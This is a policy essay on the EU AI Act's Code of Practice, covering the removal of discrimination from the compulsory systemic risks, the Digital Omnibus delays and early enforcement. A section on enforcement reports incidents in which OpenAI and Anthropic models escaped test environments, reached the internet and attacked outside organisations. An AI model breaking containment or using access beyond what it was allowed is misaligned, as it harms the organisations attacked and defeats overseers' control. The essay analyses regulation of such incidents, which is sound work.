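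Suppose that hundreds of hiring tools run on one laboratory's model, and that the model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. The laboratory has to consider non-discrimination when it compiles its list of risks. It may then reason that older software has the same fault, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. In that case, the safety chapter would not require it to test the model for this bias, estimate the harm or decide whether the harm was acceptable. Another laboratory with an equally biased model could follow the same steps and decide that the risk was systemic, because employers rely on the model only for its advanced abilities. Both could plausibly say that they had followed the Code.

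Neither laboratory could do the same with loss of control. A laboratory's staff might consider the idea absurd, but they would still have to write scenarios and look for evidence. This need not be much work for a harmless model, since the chairs accepted in the third draft that a simple but rigorous test is enough if it clearly rules a risk out. The drafters have already decided that the four specified risks are systemic for every model in the tier, but a risk to rights has to qualify again each time, and the company that decides is the one that would have to do the extra work.

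The AI Office could still reject a laboratory's reasoning about discrimination. Signatories must report to the Office on how they carried out the process, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. When they compile their lists, signatories must also take into account any information about particular risks that the Office or its scientific panel publishes.

The Act's negotiators had mixed feelings about the final code. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara welcomed it as a "compromise" and a first level of protection. Both also belonged to a group of members of Parliament who complained that it still narrowed the law. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that the group accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public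 transparency and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks.

### What companies' frameworks can show

Each signatory must write a framework explaining how it manages systemic risk. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, a web page on the drafting groups, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to sign by the end of July 2025, and Meta refused.

Most of these companies already had safety frameworks. The civil society letter of March 2025 refers to nine, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. Its signatories judged that only one tried to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. Building the Code on such documents was bound to favour the risks that companies had already chosen to study. But these frameworks predate the final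 Code, so they don't show how companies have applied its procedure since.

Two sample frameworks show how much the Code's wording could matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote both for an imaginary developer. The summary of the earlier *Safety and Security Framework*, which draws mainly on the Code's third draft, begins with "known unacceptable risks" and names the four compulsory ones. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based on the final text, begins with the process for identifying risks. METR doesn't present either as its ideal, and no company has to copy them, but a company that started from the March version would have found the four risks already listed, while the later version prompts it to look for others.

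Even a signatory's own framework doesn't show whether the company assesses discrimination, because the framework describes a general method. The company applies that method to each model separately and reports the results to the AI Office in a document about that model. It could have tested a model for bias even if its framework never mentions bias, or dismissed discrimination in a paragraph even if its framework promises to respect rights.

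The model reports would be better evidence, but the public may not see them in full. In the second draft, signatories had to publish their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. In March the chairs limited this to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, explaining that this matched the Act more closely. An outsider who wants to know why a laboratory left discrimination out may therefore have to rely on the AI Office to ask.

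### Camp conflict, industry pressure or legal interpretation

The dispute between the ethics and safety camps surfaced during the drafting. In its comments on the first draft, CDT objected that the drafters favoured theoretical safety risks over better-documented harm to rights. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the same draft that work on the listed risks would leave risks "more grounded in recent evidence" short of resources. Both objections are versions of the distraction argument. Hugging Face was still objecting to the choice of risks in its comments on the third draft.

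These complaints show that some people resented the priority given to safety, but they aren't evidence that anyone in the safety camp wanted discrimination removed from the compulsory risks. Safety advocates had little to gain from removing it, because the other risks were compulsory either way. The think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain even signed the civil society letter in defence of fundamental rights, alongside CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into the ethics camp either, because it distributes other people's models and so has commercial reasons to want lighter duties.

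The chairs' statement on the final text is the closest thing to a defence of the list from the safety side. They called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs" under "challenging legal constraints", but they did not argue that discrimination matters less than a pandemic or a cyberattack.

Industry pressure is easier to document. One paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the second draft's approach "overly prescriptive". Another, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed improvements in March but argued that parts of the text still went beyond the Act. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient. The US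 government was also hostile. Vice-President JD Vance warned European countries in February 2025 against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and Benifei told Meyer that he thought there was pressure from the United States.

None of these statements contains a specific request to remove discrimination from the list, and the associations' complaint was about reporting duties. Companies also didn't get everything they might have wanted, since loss of control, which is harder to measure than bias, stayed compulsory throughout. Meta did not sign, even with the lighter duties.

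Legal interpretation best explains why the drafters removed discrimination rather than another risk. Of the five risks that were compulsory in December, discrimination fitted least well with a test about advanced capabilities. But interpretation alone can't explain why they removed it in March, because they had named the same test in December and kept discrimination anyway. They most likely read the law more strictly in March because of pressure to simplify the Code, since according to the civil society letter, the chairs themselves gave easier compliance as one of their aims. The AI Office's concern about a uniform definition may also have contributed.

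The sides that formed in spring 2025 were also broader than the two camps. The CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in the working groups, protested that the third draft was moving away from both transparency and fundamental rights. The members of Parliament who objected to the final text came from several parties, including Benifei's social democrats and Axel Voss's Christian Democrats. When opponents attacked the whole Code shortly before publication, ALLAI's president co-signed a letter urging the Commission's president to resist them, as ALLAI's *Open Letter* reports. ALLAI defended the Code even though it had complained about the missing word "trustworthy" and the compulsory list of risks no longer included discrimination.

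## What has been enforced and what has been postponed

The original AI Act made 2 August 2026 the main date for both fundamental rights and systemic risk. On that day, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were to start applying, and the Commission was to gain the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months but did not delay the Commission's powers.

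### Dates before and after the Omnibus

The table compares the European Union's original dates with those in the Omnibus.

| Rules | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
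| High-risk uses in Annex III, including fundamental rights impact assessments | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Moved to machinery law, with new requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on generating sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

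Duties on general-purpose models were already due to apply a year before the rules for high-risk uses, and the Omnibus widened the gap to 28 months. It also delayed the rules for AI in lifts and medical devices, where the main danger is usually physical injury. The delay therefore affected product safety as well as rights, and it applied to rules for AI systems rather than those for general-purpose models.

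The directly applicable rules no longer cover machinery. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the EU's machinery law, and these must reflect the Act's requirements for providers. Someone who works beside a factory robot may therefore have much the same protection. However, the articles the Commission must reflect don't include the Act's duties for deployers, such as the factory's owner.

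Some systems could escape the high-risk rules for much longer than the 16-month delay. Under Article 111, the rules cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If a company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to shops for years without having to check it for bias under the Act. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from launch. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the company and its customers must comply by August 2030.

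How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update software often, especially software that runs on another company's model, so many tools may lose the exemption quickly. The exemption has no fixed end date, whereas providers of general-purpose models generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The original Act already contained this difference, but the Omnibus gives companies another 16 months to launch exempt tools.

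The delay also weakens some rules that took effect on time. Equality bodies can now request the documentation that companies keep under the Act, but providers of hiring tools don't have to produce most of it until December 2027. The right to an explanation covers decisions made with high-risk systems, and the article that classifies hiring tools as high-risk doesn't apply until then either. A rejected applicant probably can't use that right before then, although she can still rely on discrimination and data protection law.

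### Rights rules that went ahead

The first eight bans, most of which protect fundamental rights, took effect six months before the duties on model providers. The disclosure rules, which protect people from deception, began on schedule.

The Omnibus added the ban on "nudifier" apps, which covers only realistic images of identifiable people, not cartoons. Legislators gave companies about four months to prepare for the ban, while they gave providers of hiring tools 16 extra months.

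The Omnibus also made it easier to look for discrimination. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it afterwards. A laboratory could now check whether its model marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, but the new article doesn't oblige it to. Some rights groups criticised the change because it loosens the protection of sensitive data.

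### The first four months of enforcement

Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with the Act from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't penalise them for non-compliance for another year. According to the European Commission, the AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission had also planned to rely on warnings from its scientific panel, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This left no panel to issue warnings for ten of the twelve months, so delays affected the systemic-risk rules too.

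The Commission's new powers began just after the kind of incident that the safety camp had warned about. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Hugging Face had complained that the Code of Practice prioritised risks with less evidence, but there was now recent evidence for one of those risks, loss of control.

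In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

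On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

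Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission does open proceedings, a fine would still take some time, because rules that took effect on 10 August give companies the right to see its file and to respond in writing to its preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

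None of the reported topics is discrimination. But the European Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, still lists "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk, alongside the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. Answers to the questions about how people use models might also reveal harm to rights.

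The choice of OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence that the Office prefers safety cases, because almost any regulator would ask questions after a company's software had hacked other organisations. A choice between two equally serious cases, one about rights and one about control, would be better evidence if the Office had time for only one. The early cases show that the Office is willing to question the largest American laboratories and won't settle for what they volunteer.

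### Whether the Act covers laboratory tests

The Commission may lack the power to punish the laboratories for these incidents. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Constantin reports that, because both incidents happened during tests, lawyers argue the Act does not cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures to assess the risks of internal research.

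Article 55 gives that argument some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks, including those from a model's development. Mentioning development would add little if the Act covered nothing that happened before release. A company's lawyers could answer that the article covers flaws that development leaves in a finished model, not accidents during development. I find the Commission's side more persuasive for a company that already sells models in Europe, but no court has decided the question.

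Whether the exemption for pre-release testing applies may depend partly on which models were involved. The Next Web describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If European customers could already use that model when it escaped, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it was still testing before release, unless the test involved a different version. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't easily fit that definition.

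The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. This matters because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and Hugging Face is an American company.

The exemption is a bigger problem for the safety camp than for the ethics camp. A hiring tool can't reject anybody until an employer uses it, so applicants lose little if the Act doesn't cover laboratory work. But a model that escapes during a test could do damage before it is released. The systemic-risk rules went ahead on time, but if the lawyers are right, they don't cover one of the situations that safety advocates worry about most.

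### Staff and expert bodies

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave no figure for staff who work on fundamental rights, because the question was about advanced models. Some of the other hundred or so staff aren't regulators, because the Office also helps European AI companies find customers.

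The scientific panel has 60 members. The European Commission's list of their expertise includes model evaluation, cyber offence, misuse and the measurement of computing power, but not fundamental rights. Bengio and Samwald, who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, are both members. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The members chose him, so his appointment is stronger evidence about the panel than about the Commission. The panel also includes Judith Simon, who works on the ethics of technology, and legal scholars such as Michèle Finck.

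On 9 October 2026, the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss loss of control, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor models. Two members of the panel, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, also belonged to the 2019 expert group, which had moved self-improving AI to a footnote.

Rights organisations sit on the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. The forum also includes companies and academics, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat. The forum can only advise, whereas the panel can issue a formal alert about a model by a simple majority. The Commission can then use its powers over the model's provider, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. National authorities can also ask the panel for help, so an inspector examining a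 hiring tool could get help from its experts, possibly for a fee.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement on high-risk systems, and their staffing is harder to compare with the AI Office's. Equality bodies and data protection authorities in 27 countries almost certainly employ far more people in total, but much of their work has nothing to do with AI. Some governments were also late in setting up the authorities the AI Act requires, and the European Union gives this delay as one reason for the postponement.

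The AI Office's 40 safety specialists, by contrast, can concentrate on a few dozen companies. Bertuzzi was referring to the same unit when he complained that officials with links to effective altruism influence the Office. The published figures don't show whether the Office has any specialists in discrimination. If it has none, but does have specialists in cybersecurity, it would probably be better at spotting a hack than a biased model, whatever these officials' views.

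### Why the high-risk rules waited

Legislators delayed product safety rules too, kept the existing bans and added a new one that protects rights, so a simple preference for safety over rights doesn't explain the timetable well. They had also decided in 2024 to start the duties on models first, although that choice could itself reflect that preference.

The official explanation for the postponement is that preparations were late. Harmonised standards turn a broad duty, such as examining data for bias, into steps an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. Companies that sold high-risk systems would have had to comply in August 2026 without these standards. According to the Council of the EU's copy of the Omnibus proposal, much of the Commission's guidance was also unfinished when it made the proposal, including guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Model providers didn't have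 this problem, because the Code of Practice was ready just before their duties began.

Late standards are a weaker reason for delaying fundamental rights impact assessments. A city doesn't need an engineering standard to describe which applicants a hiring tool might harm and how they can complain. Legislators could have kept the original date for public bodies, but the assessments would have been less useful because the tool's provider would not yet have had to supply information the city needs. In autumn 2026, the Commission was also still collecting comments on a draft of the official questionnaire for the assessments.

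The AI Office, which is responsible for that questionnaire, had organised the drafting of the Code more than a year earlier. The Code had an earlier legal deadline, so this order would have made sense even to an official who cared only about rights, though the Office's staff may also have cared more about the Code.

Industry pressure explains some of the changes better than late standards do. A temporary delay in standards is no reason to move machinery permanently into another law, and manufacturers had campaigned for lighter rules on AI in products. The European Union justifies the move by citing the overlap between the two laws, which had been one of the industry's arguments. But legislators left the computing threshold for systemic risk unchanged, although the technology lobby CCIA had wanted it raised.

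The small number of model providers probably matters as much as any of this. The Code's chairs had expected very few companies to have systemic-risk duties, and one Commission office could send the first requests to about 30 companies. High-risk systems have many more providers and deployers, including small firms and town halls, and the EU needed working authorities in every member state to supervise them.

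I think late preparation and the number of organisations involved explain most of the delay, and industry pressure affected how far legislators went. None of this requires anyone to have ranked safety above rights, but rights can still fall behind because it will nearly always be quicker to regulate a handful of laboratories than thousands of employers.

Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much from providers of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give providers more time. Rights groups wanted Parliament to reject the Omnibus because they thought it weakened protection. Raposo is right that most of the duties remain in the law, but she underestimates the delay's practical value to a company that can launch an exempt tool before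 December 2027. Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. More than a quarter of voting members abstained, compared with 8% in the 2024 vote on the Act, but the totals don't show whether the abstainers thought the changes went too far or not far enough.

Four months of enforcement can't show how the authorities would balance the two kinds of risk, because most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The bans allow a somewhat fairer comparison, since they had been in force for 18 months when the Commission sent its first requests to model providers. But national authorities were mainly responsible for enforcing the bans, so the Commission's silence on them is not good evidence that it cared less about them.

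The nudifier ban will be a better test. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises systems that a laboratory builds on its own general-purpose model, so it would have to act if a laboratory's image generator produced fake nudes of real people. The office would then be handling both a rights violation and an escaped agent, possibly at the same company, and outsiders could compare how quickly it dealt with each. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, four days before the latest report on the planned investigations.
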